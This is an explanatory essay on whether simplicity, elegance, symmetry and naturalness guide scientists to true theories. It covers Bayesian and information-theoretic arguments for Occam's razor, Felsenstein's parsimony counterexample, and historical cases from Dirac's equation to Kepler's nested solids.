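# Elegance, simplicity and naturalness as guides to correct theory, and how well they have worked

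## What it means to use beauty as a guide to truth

Scientists and mathematicians often value a theory for aesthetic features, such as its simplicity, its symmetry, or the number of results that follow from a few ideas, as well as for its fit to the data. Many physicists treat these aesthetic criteria as signs that a theory is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, Aristotle already ranked a demonstration higher if it used fewer postulates, and Newton's first rule of reasoning banned superfluous causes.

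Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1963 that "beauty in one's equations" matters more than their agreement with experiment. McAllister argues in *Dirac and the Aesthetic Evaluation of Theories* that Dirac meant this seriously. Dirac thought that beauty was the real reason to believe general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and that even a well-confirmed conflict with observation would not have shown the theory's principles to be wrong.

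Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate in particle physics, admitted that physicists' aesthetic judgments are subjective and often vague. He still held, as Salvo's *A Beautiful Science* quotes him, that a sense of beauty had guided physicists "even in judging the validity of physical theories once they are developed". Rose's *String Theory and All That* quotes his explanation, which compares the physicist to a horse breeder. A breeder who calls a horse beautiful has seen many horses and knows from experience that horses of that kind win races.

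Two other remarks often appear beside these but make a different claim. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote of the scientist's interest in nature that "he takes pleasure in it because it is beautiful" (reprinted by Today in Science History). This describes a motive for studying nature, and a person could agree with it while denying that beauty is evidence of anything. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that "there is no permanent place in the world for ugly mathematics". He was talking about which mathematics lasts, and an ugly proof can still be valid.

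The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, author of the book *Lost in Math*, argues instead that relying on beauty is not a successful strategy. "Beautiful theories have been ruled out in the hundreds," she writes in a passage that Scientific American's *Beauty Does Not Equal Truth, in Physics or Elsewhere* quotes. The Wire's *Beauty is truth, truth is beauty, and other lies of physics* adds that physicists who try to repair a theory's lack of beauty spend their time on problems that are not really problems. Branahl (2024), in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics*, reaches a similar conclusion and attributes the strategy's lack of success largely to physicists' changing idea of simplicity.

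### The criteria

Simplicity means having few of something, so the word is of little use until one says what is being counted. One can count entities, either individually or by kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* gives the example of a damaged lawn. Blaming twelve rabbits assumes many animals of one kind, while blaming one rabbit and one mole assumes fewer animals but more kinds. Philosophers usually count kinds. The chemist Lavoisier did so in the eighteenth century when he argued against phlogiston, a substance that chemists had thought escaped from burning things, by saying that chemistry could explain everything without it.

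One can also count assumptions. If a man finds his front door open, the explanation that he forgot to shut it needs fewer assumptions than the explanation that a burglar picked the lock, took nothing and left. In physics, Newton needed one law of gravitation for falling apples and planets, where his predecessors had needed separate accounts. Or one can count free parameters, the numbers that have to be measured because the theory does not fix them. A taxi fare based only on a price per mile has one parameter, and extra rates for nights, luggage and airports add more. The Standard Model, physicists' accepted theory of the known particles and most of their forces, has 24 by Stephen Hawking's count, and he called it "ugly and ad hoc" partly for that reason.

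The last thing to count is the length of the description. "Every second house is red" is shorter than a list of the red houses. Length depends on the notation. Einstein's equation for gravity fits on one line, but Branahl counts 16 coupled differential equations when it is written out. Which description seems simpler also depends on the reader. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane observed that a lawyer would find "it oozes" simpler than the equation a physicist would write for the same process.

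A theory is elegant if it explains a lot with a few principles and no special adjustments. General relativity is an example, because its few principles account for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight, gravitational waves and the expansion of the universe. Some philosophers use "elegance" more narrowly, to mean that a theory's basic principles are few and concise, which is a form of simplicity. Hossenfelder's definition, which Branahl cites, requires a simple theory to have unexpectedly rich consequences, so elegance in her sense depends partly on what the physicist expected.

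Symmetry has the most exact definition. A thing is symmetrical if some change leaves it as it was. A square table, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn, and the laws of motion are the same tomorrow as today. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that a conservation law follows from each continuous symmetry of this second sort. Conservation of energy follows from the laws staying the same over time.

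In particle physics, naturalness is the requirement that observed values not depend on very precise cancellations between unrelated quantities. Adjusting quantities to cancel this precisely is called fine-tuning. If two strangers' yearly spending agreed to the cent, most people would look for a reason. Physicists felt the same unease about the Higgs boson, a particle whose mass seems to require large contributions to cancel almost exactly.

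These criteria can conflict, and the discovery of Neptune is the standard example. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated. They could either complicate the law of gravity or keep it and suppose that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. The second option kept the law simple but added an entity. It proved right, but astronomers could not have chosen it just by preferring the simpler theory, because each option was simpler in one respect.

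Branahl thinks the conflict goes deeper in particle physics, because a new kind of elementary particle changes the theory itself, whereas Neptune was one more body under unchanged laws. His example is supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that gives every known particle a heavier partner. It rests on one appealing principle but requires twice as many particles and up to 105 free parameters, so its simplicity depends on whether one counts principles or particles and parameters.

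He also distinguishes two demands for simplicity. The first is to prefer the simpler of two theories that explain the same facts. The second is to seek a theory simpler than the best one available, even when nobody has proposed an alternative. Hawking's complaint about the Standard Model was of the second kind, which needs a stronger defence because it assumes that a simpler theory exists.

### Choosing what to work on and deciding what to believe

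Dirac used beauty both to choose his research and to judge the results. Many twentieth-century philosophers of science accepted only the first use. They said that a hunch may come from anywhere, including a sense of beauty, but should then be judged by the data. In *The War Against Beauty*, Strevens quotes the physicist Brian Greene, who describes his field in much the same way. Greene says that aesthetic judgments help physicists to choose a direction but "do not arbitrate scientific discourse".

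As McAllister reconstructs it, Dirac had a reason to go further. An experiment tests a theory together with assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the physicist's approximations. When the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the failure does not show which, and Dirac used beauty to decide. Conversely, he refused to accept quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, because he found it ugly, although it agreed with measurement to within a few parts per million.

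Dirac was right that data alone do not always settle which assumption to give up, but it does not follow that beauty should decide. McAllister grants this and names two ways to justify relying on beauty. One could find a general reason why beautiful theories are more likely to be true, or show from the history of science that they have tended to lie closer to the truth. He notes that Dirac developed neither. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, raises the same difficulty about simplicity. Simple theories plainly have aesthetic and practical appeal, but it is puzzling how simplicity could be a guide to truth.

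Using beauty to choose which theory to work on needs much less justification than using it to decide which theory to believe. Elegant theories are easier to understand and calculate with, which is a reason to start with them whether or not they are more likely to be true. The philosopher Gregory Morgan has argued that beauty should sometimes guide research even if it is no sign of truth. A physicist who chooses badly loses some years, and a later experiment can expose the mistake. But someone who believes a theory because it is beautiful may stop looking for such an experiment or explain away its result.

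### How to score a track record

The historical route requires comparing how often theories with the favoured feature proved right with how often theories without it did. Suppose, for example, that a field has produced 1,000 candidate theories, of which 10 are right, and that physicists find 80% of the right theories and 20% of the wrong ones beautiful.

| | Right | Wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
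| Beautiful | 8 | 198 | 206 |
| Not beautiful | 2 | 792 | 794 |
| All | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 theories are right, and that 8 of those 10 are beautiful, as are 198 of the 990 false ones. A theory picked at random has a 1% chance of being right. A beautiful one has 8 chances in 206, or about 4%, and a plain one has 2 in 794, or about 0.25%. Beauty is therefore evidence of truth in this example. A physicist with time for only one theory should pick a beautiful one, which is about fifteen times as likely to be right as a plain one, though it is still very probably wrong.

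This result depends on the ratio of the two rates and the share of candidate theories that were right at the start. The ratio, 80% to 20%, multiplies the odds of being right by four. If half of the candidates had been right, the same sense of beauty would have raised the chance from 50% to 80%, which is high enough for belief. But when wrong theories vastly outnumber right ones, as they probably do in any field where people are guessing at new laws, most of the theories that a good sense of beauty favours will still be false.

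Defenders of beauty usually offer a list of successes. *When does the quest for beauty lead science astray?* (2018), for instance, credits the pursuit of mathematical beauty and simplicity with famous successes by nine figures, from Copernicus to Murray Gell-Mann, before it turns to the dead ends. Such a list covers only the 8 theories in the table that are both beautiful and correct. The list would be the same if physicists found 80% of the wrong theories beautiful too. But there would then be 792 beautiful failures, and beauty would be worthless as evidence, because a beautiful theory would have the same 1% chance of being correct as any other.

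The missing cells are also the hard ones to fill, because students learn the theories that worked and few people remember the rest. This selection effect leaves a biased sample of what scientists once proposed. Hossenfelder says physicists also decide in hindsight that the wrong ideas were not so beautiful after all, which moves failures out of the beautiful row. Branahl describes physicists coming to call a theory elegant once experiments have confirmed it. Either habit makes beauty look like a better guide than it was. A fair score would use judgments of beauty recorded before the result came in.

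A count of failures is no better by itself. Hossenfelder's hundreds of refuted beautiful theories count against believing a theory because it is beautiful, but the invented example contains 198 such theories, and beauty is still informative there. To show that beauty is uninformative, we would also need to know how often ugly theories were refuted.

Strevens, a philosopher of science, gives examples of both failure and success in using beauty as a guide to truth. In 1821 the entomologist William Sharp Macleay proposed that every group of animals divides into five subgroups, each of which divides into five more, and that every set of five can be arranged in a circle. His followers predicted undiscovered groups of birds wherever a circle had a gap. The scheme was collapsing by the late 1830s because naturalists had often promoted or demoted groups to get sets of five. Gell-Mann similarly predicted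 a particle from a gap in a pattern of ten, and experimenters found it in 1964. The biologist D'Arcy Thompson predicted the missing part of one dinosaur's hip bone by applying a smooth geometrical distortion to another's, and a more complete fossil later confirmed his prediction over a rival reconstruction.

Strevens concludes that the successes of aesthetic reasoning are too frequent and too important to ignore. His cases cannot establish how frequent they are, since he chose a few memorable ones whose outcomes he already knew. His proposal for a scorebook is sounder. It would rank each style of aesthetic reasoning separately in each field, because symmetry may be an excellent guide in particle physics and almost worthless in classifying animals. The horse breeder in Weinberg's analogy has something like this scorebook in his head, because he has often seen handsome horses lose and plain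 ones win. A physicist sees few theories tested in a lifetime and hears mostly about the successful ones.

The question matters a good deal for agent theory, the mathematical study of how idealised agents should form beliefs, make choices and reason about themselves. Its researchers also prefer short lists of axioms and definitions that yield a great deal, though they dispute whether a simple theory of the subject exists. They have few experiments to correct them. A proof can show what follows from a definition of rational choice, and a counterexample can show that the definition has a consequence nobody wants. Neither can confirm that the definition is the right one, so researchers choose it largely by taste.

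## Formal arguments that simpler theories are more likely to be right

Nobody has found a general argument that would justify Dirac's trust in beauty. But statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have proved several theorems about simplicity, which people often cite in support of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. The theorems define simplicity in different ways, and only some of them concern whether a theory is true.

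### The penalty on flexible theories

Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. One theory is that the coin is fair. Another is that it has an unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The fair-coin theory gives six heads a probability of 0.205, because 210 of the 1,024 possible sequences contain six heads. The unknown-bias theory gives only 0.091, because it makes all eleven possible counts of heads equally likely. This probability is an average over every possible bias, and although a 0.6 chance of heads fits the result better than a fair coin does, many other values fit it badly.

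By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two theories after an observation are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities. Someone who began at even odds should be about 69% confident that the coin is fair. If the result had been nine heads, the probabilities would have been 0.0098 for the fair coin and 0.091 for the unknown bias, and confidence in the fair coin would have fallen to about 10%. The simpler theory makes a sharper prediction, so it becomes more probable when the result is close to that prediction and much less probable when it is not.

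MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, gives a more lopsided example, the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. In one theory, each number is the previous one plus a fixed whole number. In another, each number comes from putting the previous one into a cubic formula with fractions as coefficients. Both can fit the sequence exactly, but the cubic formula could also have produced far more other sequences. If the two theories start at even odds, the four numbers therefore favour addition by about forty million to one. MacKay mentions Dirac's view of beauty as a common motive for Occam's razor and points out that this calculation does not need it. Anyone who wants to favour a theory for its beauty has to do so in the starting odds.

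The penalty falls on flexibility, and an ugly theory may have none. Two further theories of the coin show the difference.

| Theory | Probability of 6 heads | Probability of 9 heads |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.205 | 0.0098 |
| Unknown bias, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Unknown bias, between 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.247 | 0.042 |
| The chance of heads is exactly 0.6137 | 0.250 | 0.048 |

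A theory that fixes a coin's chance of heads at 0.6137 has nothing to adjust, so it receives no penalty for flexibility, even though 0.6137 is not a beautiful number. A theory that puts the chance between 0.55 and 0.65 has one free parameter, just like a theory that allows any chance, but it receives almost no penalty because its range is narrow. Counting parameters is therefore only a rough way to measure the penalty. *The exact form of the ‘Ockham factor’* (2019) gives an exact rule, in which the logarithm of the probability that a theory assigns to the data equals a measure of fit minus a measure of flexibility. A person who picks 0.6137 after counting the heads has adjusted a parameter without admitting it, so the theory's score is no longer valid.

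MacKay adds that the same penalty applies to theories that need fine-tuning. If a theory fits the data only when its parameter lies in one particular thousandth of its allowed range, and all values in that range were equally likely beforehand, the penalty is a factor of about a thousand. For a constant of nature, however, nobody knows how likely the values were beforehand, so the size of the penalty depends on an assumption.

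The starting odds between the theories are also an assumption. The philosophers Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, call the Bayesian argument circular because it assumes that simple possibilities are initially more probable. In the coin example, even odds favor the fair coin by giving the single value 0.5 as much probability as all the other values together. Someone could instead spread the probability evenly over the 101 values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The fair coin would then start at about 1% and rise to only 2.3% after six heads in ten tosses, slightly below the 2.8% for a bias of 0.6.

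This objection doesn't remove the penalty, which follows from the rules of probability once the starting odds are set. But the simple theory still has to get a decent starting chance from somewhere. For coins, that chance comes from experience, because most coins are close to fair, but there is much less experience to go on for a new law of physics.

### Predicting well and being right

When a scientist adjusts a theory's parameters to fit some data, the theory fits both the lasting pattern and the noise, the accidental variation that will not recur. Its fit therefore overstates how well it will predict new data. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that for large samples the overstatement averages about one unit of log-probability per free parameter. His criterion corrects for this by subtracting the number of free parameters from the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting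 version of the theory gives to the data.

Ten tosses are too few for the approximation to be accurate, but they show how the scoring works. For six heads, the fair-coin theory scores −1.58. The unknown-bias theory scores −1.38 for its best fit, minus 1 for its parameter, for a total of −2.38, so the fair-coin theory should predict better. For nine heads, the fair-coin theory scores −4.63 and the unknown-bias theory scores −1.95 after the same deduction, so the unknown-bias theory should predict better.

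Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that Akaike's result explains why simplicity matters in science. Theories with fewer adjustable parameters fit less of the noise in the data, so they often predict better. This argument doesn't assume that nature is simple.

A false theory can predict better than a true one. Suppose a coin's real chance of heads is 0.52. A person who estimates the chance from ten tosses will typically be off by about 0.16, while a person who wrongly assumes the coin is fair will be off by only 0.02. Akaike's criterion can also err by choosing the more complex theory. If a coin is exactly fair, the criterion still selects the unknown-bias theory about 16% of the time, and collecting more tosses does not lower that rate. With many tosses, the predictions will be only slightly worse, because the estimated chance of heads will be very close to 0.5, but a person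 who wanted to know whether the coin was fair would have the wrong answer.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also point out that Akaike's criterion measures how well a theory predicts more data of the same kind, not how well it predicts the effects of an intervention. For example, the number of ashtrays in a region may accurately predict its cancer rate, but banning ashtrays would not lower that rate.

### Weighing theories by the length of a program

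The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to base prior probabilities on simplicity. He represented all data as a string of 0s and 1s and treated each computer program that prints such a string as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program of L bits gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with that string, excluding programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one. The shortest program, whose length is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, usually contributes most. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) explains that the prior is roughly the chance that a computer would print the string if its program were random bits. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, forms its beliefs from this prior.

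Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so all sufficiently long programs must have very low probability. This is a weak constraint, because a person could still give the highest probability to a program a million bits long and have probabilities decline only beyond that length.

A program's length also depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. If one language can express a hypothesis in K bits, any other general-purpose language can express it in at most K + c bits, where c is the length of a program that translates the first language into the second. c depends on the two languages but not on the hypothesis. A translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string of a billion digits.

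With little data, the choice of programming language can matter more than everything else. Neth's example is a string that begins with ten zeros. One hypothesis is that the zeros continue forever, and another is that ones follow from the eleventh digit. In an ordinary language, the program for endless zeros is shorter, say 20 bits against 40. But another language can have "ten zeros, then ones" as a basic command and need a longer program to print only zeros, so that the lengths swap. The first language then favours endless zeros by 2²⁰ to 1, about a million to one, and the second favours the switch to ones by the same margin. Both hypotheses fit the ten zeros perfectly, so the data don't change either set of odds. Users of the two languages will confidently predict different eleventh digits, and each can say that their prediction follows from the simpler theory.

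Neth connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the made-up colour "grue". A thing is grue if it has been observed and is green, or has not yet been observed and is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "All emeralds are grue", but only to people who have a basic word for green.

Defenders of Solomonoff's approach reply that users of different languages almost certainly come to agree as data accumulate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why this is less reassuring than it sounds. If two languages are fixed first, the average complexity per digit does become the same in both as the data grow. But if the data are fixed first, the difference in complexity can be arbitrarily large, depending on which languages are then chosen. Scientists comparing theories are usually in the second position,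 with a limited body of data and a notation that somebody chose.

Solomonoff's prior is also impossible to compute, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof, due originally to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that every computable prediction method fails on some string that a program can generate. For any such method, one can build a string by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this string by running the method and choosing digits this way, but the method will never learn to predict it. Computable methods can approximate Solomonoff's prior, but Neth shows that different approximations do not always converge on the same predictions. Someone who uses an approximation because the prior itself can't be computed may therefore lose the answer to the problem of language.

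Solomonoff's predictor favors short programs, and it provably learns any pattern that a program can generate. It learns these patterns because it gives each of them some initial probability, however small, so a predictor that favored long programs would also learn them eventually. Many writers have inferred from the guarantee that preferring simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, concludes that this argument fails to justify Occam's razor, and that the real assumption is that the data come from a process a computer could carry out.

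### Fewer changes of mind

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from a similar complaint. In the abstract of his talk *Ockham's Razor and the Highway to the Truth* (2004), he compares Occam's razor to a broken thermometer. A rule that always favours simplicity cannot indicate whether the truth is simple, just as a thermometer stuck at one reading cannot indicate the temperature. Reaching the truth eventually is not enough to justify the rule either, because someone who insists on a complex theory until a set date and only then reconsiders can also get there.

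Kelly's own defence of Occam's razor concerns how often a scientist changes their mind on the way to the truth. Suppose a scientist wants to know whether a law is a straight line, a quadratic curve or a cubic one. Slight curvature can go unnoticed for a very long time, but once measurements reveal it, they rule out the straight line for good. A scientist who follows Occam's razor starts with the line, moves to the quadratic if curvature appears, and to the cubic if a further bend appears. This scientist changes their mind at most twice.

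Now suppose another scientist announces a cubic law while the data still look straight. If the data keep looking straight, she must eventually switch to a line, because otherwise she would never find the truth if the law is linear. Curvature may then appear, followed by the further bend. She will have gone from cubic to line to quadratic to cubic, changing her mind three times. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove a general version of this for methods that eventually reach the truth and never assert a theory the data have refuted. Under certain conditions on the question, the methods with the fewest changes of mind in the worst case are exactly those that never choose a more complex theory than is needed to fit the data and that keep the simplest theory until the data rule it out.

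The guarantee covers only the worst case at each level of complexity. If the bends had appeared immediately after the second scientist's announcement, she would have been right from the start and had nothing to retract. The theorem also doesn't give the probability that the law is a straight line. In *The Puzzle of Simplicity*, Kelly claims only that Occam's razor keeps scientists on "the straightest possible path to the truth".

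Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that Kelly's argument gives scientists no grounds for confidence in their simplest theories' claims about the world. The objection is fair if the razor is meant to justify belief. The argument better supports the razor as a rule for choosing which theory to work with next, although it depends on Kelly's definition of complexity, which counts the effects that might still be found. The online notebook *Occam's Razor* sympathetically criticizes Kelly's theorems for defining "complexity" and "faster" in less than compelling ways.

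### A simplicity rule that converges on the wrong answer

Kelly's theorem compares only methods that eventually reach the truth. A rule that prefers the simplest explanation does not always do so. The biologist Felsenstein (1978) proved this for a standard method of reconstructing evolution in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*. Biologists compared species on many characters, such as the presence or absence of a feature, and chose the family tree that needed the fewest evolutionary changes to explain them.

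Four species, A, B, C and D, can be arranged in three possible trees, which differ in how they pair the species. Suppose that A and C have a feature that B and D lack. The tree that pairs A with C can explain this by a single change on the branch between the two pairs, while the other trees need two changes each. The feature therefore counts in favour of pairing A with C, and the method chooses the pairing supported by the most features.

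Felsenstein supposed that the true tree pairs A with B and C with D, but that A and C lie at the ends of long branches, meaning lines of descent on which a character is likely to change because they lasted longer or evolved faster. Let the chance of a change be 30% on each long branch and 5% on each of the others, including the branch that joins the pairs. A character supports the true tree most directly when it changes on that short middle branch, which happens 5% of the time. But it changes on both long branches 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and A and C then resemble each other by coincidence. The method counts that resemblance as evidence of common descent, because one change is simpler than two.

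Summed over all the possibilities, about 4.1% of characters support the true tree, 7.9% support the tree that wrongly pairs A with C, and 2.3% support the third. The wrong tree therefore leads the true one by roughly 79 to 41 with 1,000 characters and by roughly 793 to 411 with 10,000, so more data make the biologist more confident in the wrong tree. Felsenstein showed that if P is the chance of a change on a long branch and Q the chance on a short one, with Q below one half, the method converges on the true tree only if P² ≤ Q(1 − Q). For a Q of 5%, it fails once P exceeds about 22%. The conditions under which it fails later became known as the "Felsenstein zone", and *Phylogeny of Five Taxa in the Felsenstein and Farris Zones* (Lam, 2021) extends the problem to five species.

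The method works when coincidental changes are rare, and Felsenstein did not conclude that biologists should abandon it. His model unrealistically assumed that all characters change independently and at the same rates. He left readers to decide whether the result should worry them or, because it required very unequal branches, reassure them. He also described an alternative, maximum likelihood, which chooses the tree that makes the observed characters most probable. In his example it converges on the true tree because it can allow for the long branches, but only if the biologist has the right model of how characters change.

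The example does not contradict the Bayesian penalty, because the two count different things. The tree method counts past events, and a history with fewer events is not always more probable. Whether it is more probable depends on how often such events happen, which biologists have to establish from biological evidence.

### Whether these results support a sense of elegance

A physicist who finds a theory elegant has usually not calculated its flexibility or written it as a program. The theorems can support that judgment only if theories that seem elegant also tend to be less flexible or to need shorter programs.

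The Bayesian penalty on flexible theories provides the best argument for trusting elegance. An elegant theory needs no special adjustments, so it has little flexibility to fit whatever is observed. General relativity, for example, gave the correct value for the anomalous precession of Mercury's orbit without any free parameter that Einstein could have set to match it. Physicists who admire the theory for this have good reason to be more confident in it, but only because it made a precise prediction that proved correct. An equally elegant theory with no tested predictions lacks that support, and its elegance can affect only its prior probability, which Bayes' theorem does not specify.

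Physicists also admire some flexible theories. Supersymmetry, for example, has many free parameters, which let it accommodate many experimental results. This flexibility counts against it in the Bayesian calculation, however attractive its principle is. The Bayesian argument could support elegance as a guide only if physicists judged elegance by a theory's parameters as well as its principle.

Akaike's results give a reason to use simple theories for prediction, and Kelly's give a reason to try them first, but a researcher could accept both and still believe that the truth is complicated. Solomonoff's theory comes closer to a claim about what to believe, but it needs a language in which to measure simplicity. One could think of a physicist's taste as such a language, in which some theories are short and others long, but no theorem shows that it is the right one. If it is a good one, that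 is probably because physicists acquired it from theories that had already worked, and we can check that only against the history of physics.

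## Famous cases in physics where beauty led to the right theory or the wrong one

Physicists who trust beauty tend to cite the same few theories, and their critics cite a different few. These hand-picked cases show what a physicist found beautiful, what he concluded from it, and whether he had other reasons that would have led him to the same conclusion, but not how often beautiful theories prove right. A single clear failure is also enough to refute Dirac's view that a sufficiently beautiful theory must be substantially correct.

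### Dirac's equation and the positron

In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published an equation for the behaviour of electrons in atoms. It left out special relativity, Einstein's theory of space and time, which matters for fast particles. The obvious fix was to translate relativity's formula for a particle's energy into quantum mechanics. That formula is E² = p²c² + m²c⁴, where p is momentum, m is mass and c is the speed of light, and the result is the Klein–Gordon equation. Its symmetrical form appealed instinctively to many theorists, according to *The Genesis of Dirac's Relativistic Theory of Electrons* (Kragh, 1981). But hydrogen's energy levels are split into closely spaced sublevels, and for the second level the equation predicts a splitting 8/3 times its actual size.

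Dirac disliked the equation for a different reason. Because the energy is squared, the equation contains a second derivative with respect to time, and the general rules of quantum mechanics allow only a first derivative. Relativity treats space and time alike, so he wanted first derivatives for position too. He therefore looked for a formula without squares:

E = c(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃) + βmc²

Squaring this must give the relativistic formula, so each coefficient must square to 1 and cross terms such as α₁α₂ + α₂α₁ must vanish. Ordinary numbers can't meet these conditions, but four-by-four matrices can. With these matrices, the equation implied that the electron has spin, a kind of intrinsic rotation, which Dirac had not put in. Two other physicists soon showed that it also gave the exact splitting in hydrogen.

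Kragh concludes that Dirac worked from principles and gave little weight to data. However, experiments had already supported both relativity and quantum mechanics, and Dirac needed an equation consistent with both. Among his competitors, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers seems to have reached an equivalent equation by assuming spin at the start, and three Soviet physicists derived spin effects from much more laborious equations. Without Dirac's taste, physicists would probably still have found the equation soon, though in an uglier form.

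The prediction of the positron took longer. Half of the solutions to Dirac's equation had negative energy, which made no obvious sense. In 1930 Dirac proposed that electrons already fill nearly all the negative-energy states, and that an empty state, or "hole", would look like a positively charged particle. He took the holes to be protons, partly because he hoped to build all matter from one kind of particle, and this preference for simplicity misled him. The mathematician Hermann Weyl and others pointed out that a hole must have the same mass as an electron, while a proton is about 1,836 times heavier. Dirac accepted this in 1931 and predicted a new particle, the positron, which Carl Anderson found in cosmic rays the following year. The historian Wright argues from Dirac's papers that mathematical beauty was one factor in this work, along with consistency, unification and exchanges with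 colleagues.

The same 1931 paper predicted magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole. They would make electricity and magnetism more alike and explain why electric charge comes in whole multiples of one unit. Physicists have searched for them ever since without a confirmed discovery. The searches cannot rule them out because Dirac did not predict their mass.

Schrödinger was the first to discover the Klein–Gordon equation, but he set it aside because it disagreed with the hydrogen data. Dirac (1963) argued in *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature* that Schrödinger should have trusted its beauty, since the disagreement disappeared once physicists understood spin. But physicists needed a different equation, Dirac's own, to remove the disagreement. Wolfgang Pauli and Victor Weisskopf showed in 1934 that the Klein–Gordon equation is right for particles without spin.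 The electron has spin, so a physicist who had trusted the equation's beauty in 1926 would still have been wrong about the electron.

### General relativity

Dirac claimed that Einstein, in developing general relativity, "was guided only by consideration of the beauty of these equations". McAllister, who quotes this, notes that the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar doubted it, and Einstein's own work supports that doubt.

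Einstein began with a conflict between two theories. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, but in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Nobody had explained, either, why a body's inertial mass (how hard it is to accelerate) equals its gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls it). By 1890 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed that they are equal to about one part in 20 million. Because the two are equal, everything falls at the same rate, so a person in a small closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Einstein made this the foundation of his theory.

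Einstein also used a known discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to check his theory of gravity as he developed it. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein wrote in 1907 that he hoped to account for this shift. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated it for an early version of his theory and got only 18 arcseconds. He abandoned that version in 1915, giving the shortfall as one of his reasons, and his final equations produced the full 43 arcseconds.

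Einstein's aesthetic demand that the equations keep the same form in any coordinates ruled out most alternatives. But in 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a simpler theory, which described gravity with one quantity at each point of space, where Einstein's needed ten. It also agreed with Eötvös's experiments. However, it wrongly predicted that Mercury's orbit would shift slightly backwards and that gravity would not bend light. Observers of the 1919 solar eclipse found that light does bend. Someone who judged the theories by how few quantities they used would have chosen Nordström's.

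### The omega-minus

By the early 1960s experimenters had found a large and confusing collection of particles. In 1961 Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently proposed that a symmetry, SU(3), sorts them into families, including families of eight and ten. By the summer of 1962 experimenters knew nine members of one family of ten, arranged in rows of four, three and two. The particles in these rows had masses of about 1,232, 1,385 and 1,530 MeV, increasing by about 150 MeV from one row to the next. Gell-Mann predicted a tenth particle with negative charge and a mass near 1,680 MeV. In 1964 a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York found this particle, now called the omega-minus, and its measured mass is 1,672 MeV.

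The beauty of a symmetry arguably played a larger role here than in the other two cases, because Gell-Mann had no contradiction between existing theories to resolve. But he found his pattern by sorting particles that experimenters had already measured, and a physicist could not have picked the right scheme from the symmetry alone. The physicist Shoichi Sakata had an attractive model with the same kind of symmetry. It was also more economical, since it built all the other strongly interacting particles from three known ones, but it put particles into the wrong families.

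### Beautiful theories that failed

In 1596 the astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to explain why there were six planets, the number then known, and why they lay at their particular distances from the Sun. There are exactly five regular solids, which, like the cube, have identical regular polygons as faces. Kepler proposed that a different one fits into each of the five gaps between neighbouring planets. The sphere that just fits inside the solid holds the inner planet's orbit, and the sphere that just encloses the solid holds the outer planet's.

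Each solid fixes the ratio between the radii of its two spheres. The table compares that ratio with the modern value for the planets, the inner planet's greatest distance from the Sun divided by the outer planet's least distance.

| Gap | Solid | Ratio from the solid | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury–Venus | Octahedron | 0.577 | 0.650 |
| Venus–Earth | Icosahedron | 0.795 | 0.741 |
| Earth–Mars | Dodecahedron | 0.795 | 0.736 |
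| Mars–Jupiter | Tetrahedron | 0.333 | 0.337 |
| Jupiter–Saturn | Cube | 0.577 | 0.604 |

The agreement is surprisingly good for a theory that is entirely wrong, partly because Kepler could choose the order of the solids, and the possible orders give 30 different sets of ratios. He later used Tycho Brahe's more exact observations to study Mars, and found that his best model based on circles was off by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. He replaced the circle with an ellipse. Hossenfelder writes in Erraticus' *In Physics, Beauty Doesn't Equal Truth* that ellipses struck Kepler's contemporaries as too ugly to be true. Kepler never gave up the solids, and published a new edition of the book in 1621. William Herschel's discovery of Uranus in 1781 added another gap between planets, and there is no sixth solid to fill it.

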